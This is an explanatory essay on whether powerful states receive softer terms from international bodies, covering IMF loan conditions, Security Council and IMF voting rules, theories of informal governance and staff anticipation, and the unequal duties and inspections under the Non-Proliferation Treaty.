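# Do powerful states get softer terms from international bodies and agreements?

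## What softer terms are, and how power enters international bodies

International organisations and treaties set rules for states that differ widely in wealth, military strength and voting rights. Political scientists and international lawyers have long asked whether those rules burden all states equally. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has 191 member countries, lends to governments in financial crisis. Much of the statistical evidence comes from the IMF because it makes its loans conditional on policy changes and keeps a record of those conditions. The question arises again with proposals for international oversight of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), since the states under inspection would be among the most powerful.

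Kenya's dealings with the IMF show what unequal treatment might look like. Its programme of March 1996 to March 1999 carried an average of 2 conditions a quarter, compared with 4.75, 3.75 and 5.25 for its programmes of 1993, 2000 and 2003. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013) point out in *Politics and IMF Conditionality* that the lighter programme, unlike the others, overlapped with Kenya's time on the United Nations Security Council, in 1997 and 1998. Kenya voted with the United States, the United Kingdom and France on 126 of 127 resolutions there. It abstained on the other, as did France, when the three powers split.

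The programme began seven months before Kenya won its seat in October 1996, so the seat can hardly explain the loan's initial terms unless the lenders foresaw the election. The IMF adds and drops conditions while a programme runs, so the seat could have affected later terms. But Kenya's economy differed between 1993, 1996, 2000 and 2003, and a count of conditions gives a painful one the same weight as a trivial one. A single case also cannot show whether a pattern exists across many states and years.

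### Four points at which terms can soften

Softer terms are fewer or easier duties, lighter monitoring, or weaker penalties than a comparable state would get for the same conduct. So a loan with few conditions is not soft if every similar borrower gets the same terms. Leniency can enter at four points.

- The duties written down. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accepts five states as nuclear-armed and forbids nuclear weapons to every other party.
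- The conditions set for one state. Kenya's 2 conditions a quarter, against 3.75 or more in its other programmes, would be an instance if its circumstances were otherwise alike.
- The monitoring. Chinese officials reportedly pressed World Bank staff to improve China's rating in a prominent Bank publication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.
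- The penalty for a breach. The political scientist Randall Stone found that the IMF punished broken loan conditions much more weakly when the borrower mattered to the United States, as Dreher and colleagues report.

Some kinds of softer terms are easier for outsiders to see than others. Anyone can read unequal duties in a treaty's text, which the disadvantaged states also signed. An unequal penalty is visible only after a breach, and only if someone can find another state that did the same thing and was punished more harshly. A government may also accept strict conditions on paper and then face no penalty for ignoring them, so a study that counts only conditions can miss this leniency.

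### The veto, the reserved seat and the weighted vote

The UN Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members elected for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced on the United Nations' *Voting System* page, non-procedural decisions need nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". A single permanent member's vote against a resolution therefore defeats it, even if the other fourteen members support it. Abstaining does not defeat a resolution, so a permanent member can let one pass without endorsing it.

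Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement, and Article 52(3), which deals with settlement through regional bodies. The duty does not apply to sanctions and the use of force, which come under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto enforcement measures against itself or any state it wants to protect.

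The nine-vote rule also gives the elected members some influence. Even when all five permanent members agree, they need votes from four of the ten elected members, so seven elected members can block a text by withholding their votes. A government with a two-year seat and little power of its own may therefore have a vote that larger states want.

A permanent seat has a value apart from the veto, because its holder takes part in every negotiation and never has to win an election. Until 2016 the IMF gave a milder version of this privilege to the five members with the largest financial stakes, which could each appoint a director to the Executive Board that runs the organisation day to day. Members now elect all the directors, under a reform described in the IMF's *Governance Structure*. But the Congressional Research Service notes that US citizens have by custom held the presidency of the World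 Bank, which lends for development, and the second-highest post at the IMF since the two institutions began, and that a Chinese citizen has held one of the IMF's deputy posts for more than a decade.

In the IMF and the World Bank, weighted voting gives more votes to members with larger financial stakes. Each IMF member has an equal number of basic votes plus further votes in proportion to its quota, the core financial contribution that broadly follows the size of its economy. The United States has the largest share, at 16.49% of the total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025). Major policy decisions require 85%, and the other 190 members together hold 83.51%, so none of those decisions can pass if the United States votes against it. In the World Bank's main lending arm, the IBRD, members share 5.55% of the votes equally and receive the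 rest according to the stock they hold, under the *IBRD Articles of Agreement*. The United States had 16.05% of those votes on 1 April 2026, according to the Bank's *United States* page.

The 85% rule applies only to some IMF decisions. In the IMF's (2016) list of special majorities, these include changes to quotas, gold sales, expulsion of a member and amendment of the founding articles. Some other decisions need 70%. Approval of an ordinary loan is not on the list.

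| IMF decision | Votes needed | Can the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the founding articles | 85%, from three-fifths of the members | Yes |
| Changing members' quotas | 85% | Yes |
| Expelling another member | 85% | Yes |
| Suspending a member's voting rights | 70% | No |
| Approving an individual loan | Simple majority | No |

The United States therefore has no formal veto over a loan. Members with a majority of the votes can approve a loan that it opposes or refuse one that it favours. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office calculated in 2008 that a fifth of the member countries could muster that majority. Votes on loans are unusual, however, because the Executive Board normally decides by consensus (IMF 2024). If the United States shapes the terms of particular loans, it must do so by assembling allies, persuading staff, or using informal governance, the unwritten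 practices that let leading states override ordinary procedures when the stakes are high for them.

The 85% rule does give the United States control over the IMF's constitution. In 2023 the IMF's governors approved an increase in quotas. Congress must authorise the US share and had not done so by December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the package cannot take effect without the United States. The same rule slows any redistribution of votes. China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but its voting shares at the IMF and the World Bank have lagged far behind, so a state's formal votes can be a poor guide to its economic weight.

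A member that can block a proposal cannot necessarily pass one. Voting theorists use a power index to measure how often a member's votes would change the result across the possible coalitions. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) summarises Dennis Leech's calculations, which put US power at the IMF well above the country's share of votes but show it falling steeply as the required majority rises. A high threshold makes it easy for the United States to block a proposal and hard to pass one. Leech objected that the 85% rule severely limits the whole body's ability to decide.

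Weaker states accepted these arrangements knowingly, and in return they got some protection through clauses that let members leave. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans) traces the IMF's exit clause to the negotiations of 1944, when small countries feared that large ones would outvote them. An adviser to the US State Department argued at the time that the freedom to withdraw would restrain the larger voters. The founding treaties of other organisations show a similar bargain. Exit clauses appear in 77% of treaties that weight votes, 57% of those that give each state one vote and decide by majority, and 41% of those that require unanimity, where every member already has a veto. However, the right to leave is worth little to a government that urgently needs a loan.

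### Powerful states and protected states

Arguments about favouritism often conflate the claim that a powerful state escapes the rules itself with the claim that it obtains leniency for a state it favours. A protected state gets softer terms because a more powerful state values its support, rather than because of its own power. Kenya in 1997 would be a protected state if the suspicion about its programme is right. China would be a powerful state acting on its own behalf if its officials did push for a higher rating for China at the World Bank.

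This difference limits what the evidence can show. Most studies of lending cover only protected states, because the strongest states seldom borrow. Among the 101 countries that Dreher and colleagues examined for 1992 to 2008, Russia was the only permanent member of the Security Council with IMF programmes. It drops out of their analysis because they compare each country's years with a Council seat to its years without one, and Russia had a seat throughout. A finding that elected members get lighter conditions is evidence of what the large shareholders can do for other states, but it does not establish how the IMF would treat the United States as a borrower.

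China is a partial exception, as a permanent member that still borrows from the World Bank. It was the Bank's largest borrower in 2017 and now ranks eighteenth, and the Bank has announced that it will stop lending to China after 2031, according to The Standard's *China's funding of development institutions is up sharply*. Since 2016 China's income per head has been above the level at which the Bank opens discussions about ending its loans. China's continued borrowing does not by itself show softer terms, because a 2018 agreement among the Bank's members gives every borrower the final decision to stop borrowing.

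Argentina may be a recent member of the protected group. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions* reports that in 2025 the IMF agreed to lend Argentina $20 billion at the urging of the United States, whose president considered Argentina's president a close ally. The IMF made economic reforms a condition of the loan. US backing may have helped Argentina get the loan, but to show that Argentina also got softer terms, we would need evidence that the reforms were lighter than those another government in the same trouble would have faced.

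A powerful state can also threaten a borrower with harsher terms. Zimbabwe negotiated an IMF loan in 1992, while it was on the Security Council, and was reportedly threatened with extra conditions if it did not support the United States on resolutions about Iraq. It voted for both resolutions. John Bolton, then the US official in charge of relations with international organisations, later confirmed to Dreher and colleagues that Washington applied political pressure over important resolutions, but he did not recall using the IMF to do it.

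### What a fair test needs

Zimbabwe's loan also shows why it is hard to tell whether a country received softer terms. Its 8.25 conditions a quarter almost matched the average of 8.26 across the IMF programmes in the same study. Yet Zimbabwe's economic position may have called for stricter terms than the average, and the IMF required only two policy changes before paying out the first money, against a norm of about eight. Whether Zimbabwe's terms were soft depends on what a country in the same position, but without a Council seat, would have faced. Loan size causes a similar difficulty. A government with a Council seat may receive more aid directly from the United States, need a smaller IMF loan, and so face fewer conditions without any favour from the IMF. A fair test has to hold factors such as economic position and loan size constant.

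A study of this question also needs a measure of power or political importance that the outcome did not cause. Governments that vote with the IMF's main shareholders in the UN General Assembly are more likely to receive loans, but the loans may have bought the votes, or a shared outlook may explain both. Holding an elected seat on the Security Council is a more useful measure. Africa has three of the ten elected seats, Asia two, Latin America two, Eastern Europe one, and the group of Western European and other states two. African states mostly take turns, and no elected member can serve two terms in a row, so the timing of a country's membership has little to do with its loan negotiations. The allocation is not random, since Brazil and Japan win seats far more often than their neighbours. Dreher and colleagues therefore call membership only "quasi-exogenous", meaning largely but not wholly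 independent of the outcome they want to explain.

The third requirement is to allow for selection effects. States choose which agreements to join and help to write them, so their observed compliance is not a fair sample of how they behave under rules in general. A government that expects to break a rule can decline to sign, and a powerful one can have the rule drafted to fit what it already does. Either government can keep a clean record without restraining itself. States can also leave. Early in Donald Trump's second term, the United States withdrew from 66 international bodies, by GZERO Media's count, and its later conduct will not appear in those bodies' records of how members behave.

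A similar problem arises in lending, because a government that expects harsh terms from the IMF may borrow elsewhere or put off borrowing, and its case then never enters the data. Comparing a country with itself at different dates, as in the Kenyan example, controls for lasting differences between countries but not for the government's choice of when to ask for a loan.

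## Why organisations might bend their rules for powerful states

A state's outside option is what it could get by leaving, ignoring or replacing an organisation. A government that borrows elsewhere to avoid the IMF's conditions, for example, is using its outside option. Some states have much better outside options than others, and Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) bases a theory of favouritism on this inequality. Stone's *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013) restates the theory alongside studies that tested or disputed it. Other scholars attribute unequal treatment to the organisations' staff or to the way states write the rules, and some doubt that power explains most breaches.

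### Informal governance as a bargain

Stone distinguishes formal, structural and informal power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Structural power comes from having an option outside the organisation that is attractive to the state but harmful to other members. The United States, for example, can often get more by bargaining over trade with one country at a time than by working through the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers global trade rules and hears disputes about them. A state can benefit from its outside option without using it, because other members adjust their behaviour to keep the state in. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for instance by lobbying the head of an organisation. Large states have better information and quicker access to senior staff, and other members usually defer to them when their own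 key interests are not at stake.

In ordinary times members follow the formal rules, which make decisions predictable. Sometimes, however, a rule would seriously harm a state that has a good alternative to membership. That state cannot credibly promise to obey, because everyone can see that it would do better by leaving. The other members therefore accept an unwritten bargain. They tolerate an exception when the strong state has a lot at stake, and in return they get more control over everyday decisions than their own power would win them.

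In a hypothetical case, membership is worth 10 to each of two states, and obeying the rules in a crisis would leave either one worse off by 5.

| | Strong state | Weak state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of leaving (outside option) | 7 | 2 |
| Value of staying and obeying | 5 | 5 |
| Value of staying with an exception | 10 | 10 |
| What it does without an exception | Leaves | Stays and obeys |

When a rule burdens a strong state and a weak one equally, both would like an exception, but only the strong state can make the other members grant it. If the weak state gets a benefit of 5 from obeying and would get only 2 outside the organisation, the other members can hold it to the rules while giving the strong state softer terms.

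The strong state does not need an exception every time. If it lost 2 instead of 5 in a routine dispute, obeying would leave it with 8, more than the 7 it could get outside, so it would obey. If its outside option fell from 7 to 4, it would obey even in the crisis. The theory predicts exceptions when the stakes are high, and fewer of them as a leading state declines. Stone expects the United States to show more restraint as its structural power shrinks.

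The cost of 5 could come from a duty that binds the strong state, or from the harm that state suffers when an ally fails to get a loan. Stone argues that leaders of poor countries can put effective pressure on an organisation only by asking a leading state, usually the United States, to intervene for them. The United States demands political concessions in return. So the theory also covers protected states, but in their case the patron's outside option is the one that matters.

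Exceptions also harm the other members. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary member gains 6 from the organisation, loses 1 each time another state gets an exception, and could get 2 outside. After three exceptions it still gains 3 and prefers to stay. After the fourth it gains 2 and is indifferent, and after the fifth it leaves. In practice a member could not calculate this exactly, and it might leave earlier if it expected many more exceptions. *Controlling Institutions* defines legitimacy in terms of this voluntary participation, so an organisation loses legitimacy as membership becomes less attractive than leaving.

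Members try to keep interference rare by discouraging it, usually through bad publicity. If they discourage it too strongly, the leading state may disengage, but if they allow too much, the organisation may lose legitimacy. In Stone's examples, the United States sidelined the Security Council when it would not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, while the IMF followed US preferences so closely that it lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world.

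How difficult it is for a powerful state to interfere also depends on how an organisation makes decisions. The IMF's opaque procedures and weak Executive Board make it easy to intervene quietly. A court-like body is harder to influence because its members must give legal reasons for each decision and the parties are not supposed to lobby them. Stone's theory therefore predicts more favouritism in loans than in trade rulings. Within lending, it predicts exceptions for countries that matter to the United States when those countries urgently need money.

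In *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, Verdier finds that informal governance can last in mild versions of the prisoner's dilemma when outside options exist. In this game theory problem, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat.

Kleine's study of how the European Union makes laws is harder to reconcile with the theory. As Stone reports, Kleine found that governments often set aside the treaties' voting procedures to spare a member that faced serious trouble at home. The government holding the rotating presidency judged whether a plea was genuine. Kleine found no evidence that this deference depended on a state's material resources. Stone suggests that this is because routine legislation has low stakes, and that power mattered a great deal when the eurozone bailouts affected critical German interests. Stone may be right,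 but this explanation makes the theory harder to refute, since its defenders can attribute any absence of favouritism to low stakes. A fair test would need to measure the stakes independently of the outcome.

### Staff who anticipate what the leading state wants

In Stone's theory, the leading state intervenes to get its exception. But it may not need to if the staff already know which proposals will pass. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, version of April 2026) presents a formal model of this possibility. In the model, an organisation funds development projects, much as the World Bank does.

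In the model, staff gain from every project the organisation funds, but they must put effort into preparing each proposal and lose reputation if the members reject one. They have no interest in development or geopolitics. In the main version of the model, the leading state cares only about political benefits and supports any project whose political value to it exceeds its share of the cost. The other members want projects that promote development, though they also weigh private benefits and costs.

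In the model, everyone can see a project's political value, but each party has only its own imprecise estimate of how much the project will do for development. "Expertise" means the precision of the staff's estimate. The staff decide whether to recommend the project and, if they do, disclose their estimate. The leading state and the members then declare their support or opposition, and the project goes ahead if its supporters hold at least half of the votes. The chair can judge this without a formal vote by taking each member's voting weight into account.

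The staff are therefore taking a gamble each time they recommend a project. Let *c* be the cost of preparing a proposal, *ρ* the loss from a rejection and *ψ* the gain from an approval. Recommending a project is worthwhile when the probability of approval, *p*, is high enough:

*p* ≥ (*c* + *ρ*) / (*ψ* + *ρ*)

If *c* and *ρ* are both 1 and *ψ* is 3, the staff need at least an even chance of approval.

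The leading state's votes change that chance. If it holds a share *α* of all votes, a project needs a fraction (1 − 2*α*)/(2 − 2*α*) of the other members' votes when the leading state supports it, and 1/(2 − 2*α*) when the leading state opposes it. With a share of 16%, close to that of the United States in the World Bank's main lending arm, these fractions are about 40% and 60%. The staff will therefore recommend a project of modest developmental value if the leading state supports it, but will require a better one if the leading state objects. Malis and colleagues call this adjustment "shading".

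Shading produces bias without anyone applying pressure. It also means that funded projects the leading state supported will, on average, do less for development than funded projects it opposed, because its support lets weaker proposals through. This difference does not show that the leading state prefers bad projects.

The gap between the two standards widens as the leading state gains votes and narrows as the staff gain expertise. When the staff's estimates are precise, members rely on them and support good projects whatever the leading state thinks, so the staff need its votes less. The bias disappears if the staff have perfect expertise and the members' private interests are small.

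But a leading state that has lost this influence may decide to leave. If expertise is perfect and the state's political gains and losses from projects are equally large, a state that dislikes at least half of the projects will never join. If the staff know too little, however, the other members have no reason to pay for the organisation. Malis and colleagues conclude that an organisation can keep both the leading state and the other members only if its expertise is neither too low nor too high. As in Stone's theory, the organisation has to accept some bias to keep the leading state in.

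The leading state's vote share also has an upper limit. As it approaches half, projects pass regardless of merit and the other members would refuse to join. Harry Dexter White, who led the US side in the negotiations that created the IMF, recognised this problem and argued that voting power strictly proportional to contributions "would destroy the truly international character of the Fund". But giving the leading state too few votes can also hurt members, because the staff may then recommend very few projects.

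Between January 1977 and April 1978 the international financial institutions voted on more than 500 loans. The United States opposed 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 were approved. The votes alone cannot show whether the United States had little influence or whether staff had already held back weaker proposals that Washington disliked. Under the model, the second explanation also fits the record, because the proposals that reached a vote would have been strong enough to pass without US support.

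Other research suggests that staff anticipating what powerful states want explains only part of the bias. According to Malis and colleagues, Clark and Dolan found that World Bank staff implicitly absorb the preferences of their political masters. Copelovitch found that IMF staff gain autonomy when the largest shareholders disagree, which implies that bias should be strongest when those shareholders agree. Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis examined the comments of IMF Executive Board members in 3,111 discussions of developing countries from 1995 to 2015. Interventions by the five most powerful members tracked their trade and aid interests, so these governments do not rely only on staff to anticipate what they want.

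Staff can also have their own preferences, which the model rules out. Stone reports Jeffrey Chwieroth's finding that the IMF made larger loans to countries whose top economic officials had trained in Anglo-American economics departments. Countries with close political ties to the United States also received larger loans. If the same countries had both such officials and close US ties, researchers who ignored officials' training might mistake a preference for like-minded economists for a favour to an American ally.

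The model also covers only project approval. It would apply to inspections or penalties only if inspectors suffered when members rejected their findings, as the World Bank's staff do when members reject a project.

### Rules that suit the states that wrote them

A powerful state may rarely need an exception if the rules already fit its interests. According to Stone, Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that the most powerful states create international institutions for their own purposes and generally skew them in their own favour. Any inequality would then be in the written obligations themselves.

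However, weaker states can influence the drafting of treaties by forming coalitions and exploiting blocking positions, as Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance*. At the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea, a group of landlocked and geographically disadvantaged states that included Switzerland, Nepal and Bolivia held a crucial position. The United States could not dictate the text, but after more than a decade of negotiation, a new US administration found the convention unacceptable and derailed it.

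Powerful states may also agree to rules that look harsh because they do not expect anyone to apply them. Marcoux and Urpelainen make this argument about environmental treaties in the collection that Stone introduces. Governments that want to satisfy campaigners at home press for impressive penalties. The countries that would face those penalties sign if they are confident of escaping them, and the more powerful they are, the more confident they can be. Marcoux and Urpelainen found evidence consistent with this in treaty data. If they are right, severe penalties on paper do not necessarily mean that a treaty treats powerful states severely.

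### Breaches that power may not explain

Chayes and Chayes doubt that most breaches are deliberate. They assume that states tend to keep their agreements, because officials follow established rules out of routine, treaties reflect the interests of the states that negotiated them, and governments feel obliged to obey the law. They acknowledge that nobody can prove this in general, or prove the opposite view that states break treaties whenever it suits them, but they argue that their assumption is plausible and useful to people who want to improve compliance.

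On this view, most breaches result from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. A treaty that requires a 30% cut in sulphur dioxide emissions, for example, obliges a government to regulate power stations and cars. The government needs scientific advice, competent officials and money, and may fail even if it tries sincerely. The remedies are clearer rules, better ways to settle disputes, and technical and financial help. Critics call this approach the managerial school. If it is right, poor states will breach more often, and other states will excuse them because of their limited capacity rather than their importance.

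Some of Chayes and Chayes's own examples suggest that ambiguity helps powerful states most. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the WTO, prohibited import quotas, so US trade lawyers devised a "voluntary" arrangement under which Japanese steel producers limited their own sales to the United States. During the Reagan administration, a legal unit in the US Defense Department checked missile-defence tests against its own classified rules and concluded that the tests complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Chayes and Chayes think it unlikely that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests whose limits outsiders could not observe. Wealth and expertise help a state both to comply and to argue that it has complied, so it is difficult to separate capacity from power.

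Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but suspect a selection effect. They imagine a school orchestra that makes few mistakes even after a cut in rehearsals. The musicians may have chosen easier pieces. Similarly, states may comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how much it requires states to change their behaviour, compared with what they would do without it.

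In a model of two states that have agreed to cut tariffs, each gains from the agreement but would gain more by secretly raising its own tariff. As the agreed cuts become larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. To deter cheating, each state threatens to suspend the agreement for long enough to wipe out the cheater's gain. In one example, tariffs start at 100% and the interest rate is 5% per period. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% then needs the threat of a two-period suspension, and even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut larger than 37.19%. The exact figures depend on the assumed preferences, but the general result is that deeper agreements need heavier punishment.

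Downs and colleagues use the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the warships of the leading naval powers, as a counterexample to the managerial school. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than Japan had announced. Two converted American aircraft carriers each weighed nearly 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit for conversions. These governments could have built smaller ships, and confusion about the wording cannot explain excesses this large.

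Downs and colleagues discuss enforcement in general, not favouritism, but their argument also applies to unequal states. A punishment deters only if the offender loses at least as much from it as it gained by cheating, and other states can usually hurt a small economy more easily than a large one. Downs and colleagues also quote Chayes and Chayes as saying that only major powers can impose sanctions unilaterally. A demanding treaty could therefore constrain weak states more than strong ones, even if nobody wanted to treat them differently.

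### Safeguards for weaker members

Vetoes and exit clauses may limit how far a strong state can bend the rules. Daßler and colleagues found that treaties were more likely to contain these safeguards when the founding members were more unequal in power. In the invented example, an exit clause would make it easier for the ordinary member to leave at the fifth exception, so its threat to leave would be more credible. A veto would let that member block a harmful decision.

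If these safeguards work, they should reduce unequal treatment. Comparing organisations that have exit clauses with those that do not would be a poor test of this, because founders add safeguards where power is most unequal. Favouritism and safeguards might therefore appear together even if the safeguards reduce favouritism. Strong states can also use the safeguards themselves. Daßler and colleagues warn that declining Western powers now use vetoes and exit clauses to extract concessions. In the invented example, an easy exit is worth more to the state that could get 7 outside than to the one that could get 2.

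Changes in procedure can also limit informal influence. Kevin Morrison, whose work Stone summarises, found that in the 1980s developing countries with a seat on the World Bank's Executive Board received a larger share of the Bank's fund for its poorest members. Their advantage shrank and eventually disappeared after the Bank tied the money to staff ratings of each country's performance. However, the United States and other large donors had used their own informal influence to push for this reform, by linking their contributions to it.

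### Observations that would separate the accounts

Several of these accounts could explain a loan on easy terms to an American ally. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence about when the leniency appears, who introduces it and what reduces it.

| Account | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|
| Informal governance | A state follows the rules in routine matters and gets an exception only when a powerful government has a lot at stake and intervenes |
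| Anticipation by staff | Staff drafts favour the state before any government intervenes, even in routine cases, and do so less where the staff have better information |
| Rules written by the powerful | Powerful states seldom breach the rules, and receive the normal penalty when they do |
| Lack of capacity | Among equally capable states, power makes no difference to breaches or penalties, and technical help reduces breaches |
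| Need for enforcement | Capable states breach demanding agreements more often than easy ones, and do so less when they expect heavier penalties |
| Legal safeguards | Unequal treatment declines within an organisation after its weaker members gain a veto or an easier exit |

Intervention and anticipation are especially hard to tell apart because both can produce the same final terms. The best evidence would come from comparing the terms the board approved with a staff draft written before any contact with the leading state, but the IMF's opaque procedures make such evidence hard to obtain. A more practical test is to compare urgent cases with routine ones. If leniency appears only when an important country is in crisis, intervention is the more likely explanation. If it is just as common in small, routine loans, the staff are probably anticipating what the large shareholders want.

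## Unequal duties in arms-control treaties and the Security Council veto

Treaty texts and Security Council votes are public, so unequal treatment is easier to trace in them than in the IMF's private loan negotiations.

### Two classes of member in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states met that test, and they are the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council, although China and France joined the treaty only in 1992. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the version published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, gives the two classes these duties:

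| Subject | Nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing nuclear weapons | No prohibition | May not make or acquire them |
| Transferring weapons | May not give them to anyone | May not receive them |
| Inspection | No duty to accept it | Must accept it for all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith |
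| Amending the treaty | Each can block a change | Can block a change only while on the governing board of the inspecting agency |
| Leaving the treaty | Three months' notice | Three months' notice |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines the inspection duty much more precisely than the disarmament duty. The first non-nuclear-weapon members had to start negotiating an inspection agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to bring it into force within 18 months of starting. The disarmament article sets no deadline for results. Inspectors can report a non-nuclear-weapon state for hiding material, but no organisation has the job of judging whether a government has negotiated disarmament in good faith, or of reporting a nuclear-weapon state for keeping its arsenal.

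An amendment to the treaty needs the approval of a majority of its members, including every nuclear-weapon state. Any one of the five can therefore block a change to its own privileges.

However, the treaty favours states that had the bomb by a certain date, which is not quite the same as favouring powerful states. In 1968 Japan and West Germany had larger economies than China, yet they took on the heavier duties. India exploded its first device in 1974, too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. The non-nuclear-weapon states also received benefits in return, including a right to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build weapons.

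### Inspection by invitation

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses declarations, measurements and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a non-nuclear-weapon state must open all its peaceful nuclear activities to these checks, wherever they take place. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 182 states with such agreements.

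The five nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements instead. They made these offers to ease complaints that the treaty discriminates, according to the *Hiroshima Report 2026*, a yearly assessment of nuclear policy by the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace. The United States also had a commercial reason. Its agreement is meant to show other countries that safeguards will not put their industries at a disadvantage against American ones, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American civil nuclear plants.

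Under the US agreement (text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists), the government lists the facilities that have no direct national security significance. It may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate", and it may withdraw nuclear material from a listed facility. The IAEA selects which listed facilities to inspect. The list has close to 300 entries, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, but the IAEA has no obligation to apply safeguards at any facility it has not selected.

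It selects very few. The Hiroshima report gives these figures for 2024, along with the access each state allows under its additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information. In most countries the protocol also lets inspectors visit places outside their routine inspections ("complementary access").

| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards in 2024 | Complementary access |
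|---|---|---|
| China | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | None |
| France | 1 fuel plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | Limited |
| Russia | 1 storage facility | None |
| United Kingdom | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities | Limited |
| United States | 1 storage facility | Similar to that in non-nuclear-weapon states |

Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) lists the same ten facilities for 2022. The IAEA counted 688 facilities under comprehensive agreements in 2023, so the five nuclear-weapon states accounted for only 1.4% of all safeguarded facilities, although some of them have among the world's largest nuclear industries.

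However, counting facilities exaggerates the gap. The same ten facilities held 16% of the nuclear material under safeguards, measured in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount needed for one bomb. They also held 90% of the separated plutonium, which is among the easiest materials to turn into a weapon. The IAEA appears to have chosen sites with large concentrations of sensitive material.

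The number of visits is harder to establish because the IAEA does not publish it for these states, but national authorities give some figures. France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024, and inspectors made 10 visits to three of them, taking 61 person-days in total. The British nuclear regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in its annual report for the same year. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, also inspects French civil facilities, so IAEA figures understate the outside scrutiny that France receives. Euratom stopped inspecting British facilities when Britain left the EU.

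The IAEA is partly responsible for the small number of inspections. The United States offers it hundreds of facilities, and it currently inspects one. The agency has a limited budget, and other members learn much more from an inspection in Japan than from the same inspection in the United States. If Japan moved civil plutonium into a weapons programme, it would commit the breach that safeguards exist to detect, whereas the United States would break no duty under the Non-Proliferation Treaty by doing so. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have lighter duties under the treaty, which explains their lighter monitoring without any favouritism by the inspectors.

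The difference also affects what the IAEA can conclude. For 75 non-nuclear-weapon states, it found that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use at the end of 2024. For the five nuclear-weapon states, it could draw conclusions only about material in the selected facilities. It concluded that this material had either remained in peaceful use or been withdrawn by the state as the agreement allows. In 2022 the IAEA stated that France, Russia and the United Kingdom had withdrawn none, but it did not say the same of China or the United States.

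Even the additional protocols serve a different purpose in nuclear-weapon states. The UK government (2018) agreed to describe its nuclear research when the work is "for or in co-operation with, or otherwise relevant to," a non-nuclear-weapon state. These declarations can help the IAEA spot a secret programme in another country, but they reveal little about Britain's own nuclear programme.

The non-nuclear-weapon states still object to the arrangement. In 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, again called on the five nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive safeguards. Many of its members also resist pressure to make the additional protocol compulsory. Brazil has pointed out that the treaty's members agreed in 2010 that comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should apply to all states once nuclear weapons have been eliminated.

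### India's exemption from export rules

India obtained easier terms although it is not one of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It never joined the treaty, and it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. The 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, which prompted the main nuclear exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 the group's guidelines ruled out most nuclear exports to any state outside the five that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. India refused such safeguards because it wanted to keep its weapons programme.

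In September 2008 the group exempted India from this condition. The United States had promised India in 2005 that it would seek the change, and it lobbied the other members, several of which had serious doubts. The group decides by consensus, so Austria, Ireland or New Zealand could have blocked the exemption, but all three eventually accepted it.

In return, India separated its civil facilities from its military ones, placed the civil ones under safeguards, and repeated its pledge not to test again. The Hiroshima report lists 11 power reactors, 3 fuel plants and 2 storage facilities under safeguards in India, more than in the five nuclear-weapon states combined. However, India's additional protocol resembles those of China and Russia and grants no complementary access.

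The exemption did not violate the text of the treaty. Article III lets members supply a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the supplied material itself comes under safeguards. The stricter requirement, for safeguards on everything the buyer has, came from the suppliers' own guidelines and from a commitment the treaty's members made at their 1995 conference. Critics argued that the exemption breached this commitment and gave a state outside the treaty the main commercial benefit of joining it.

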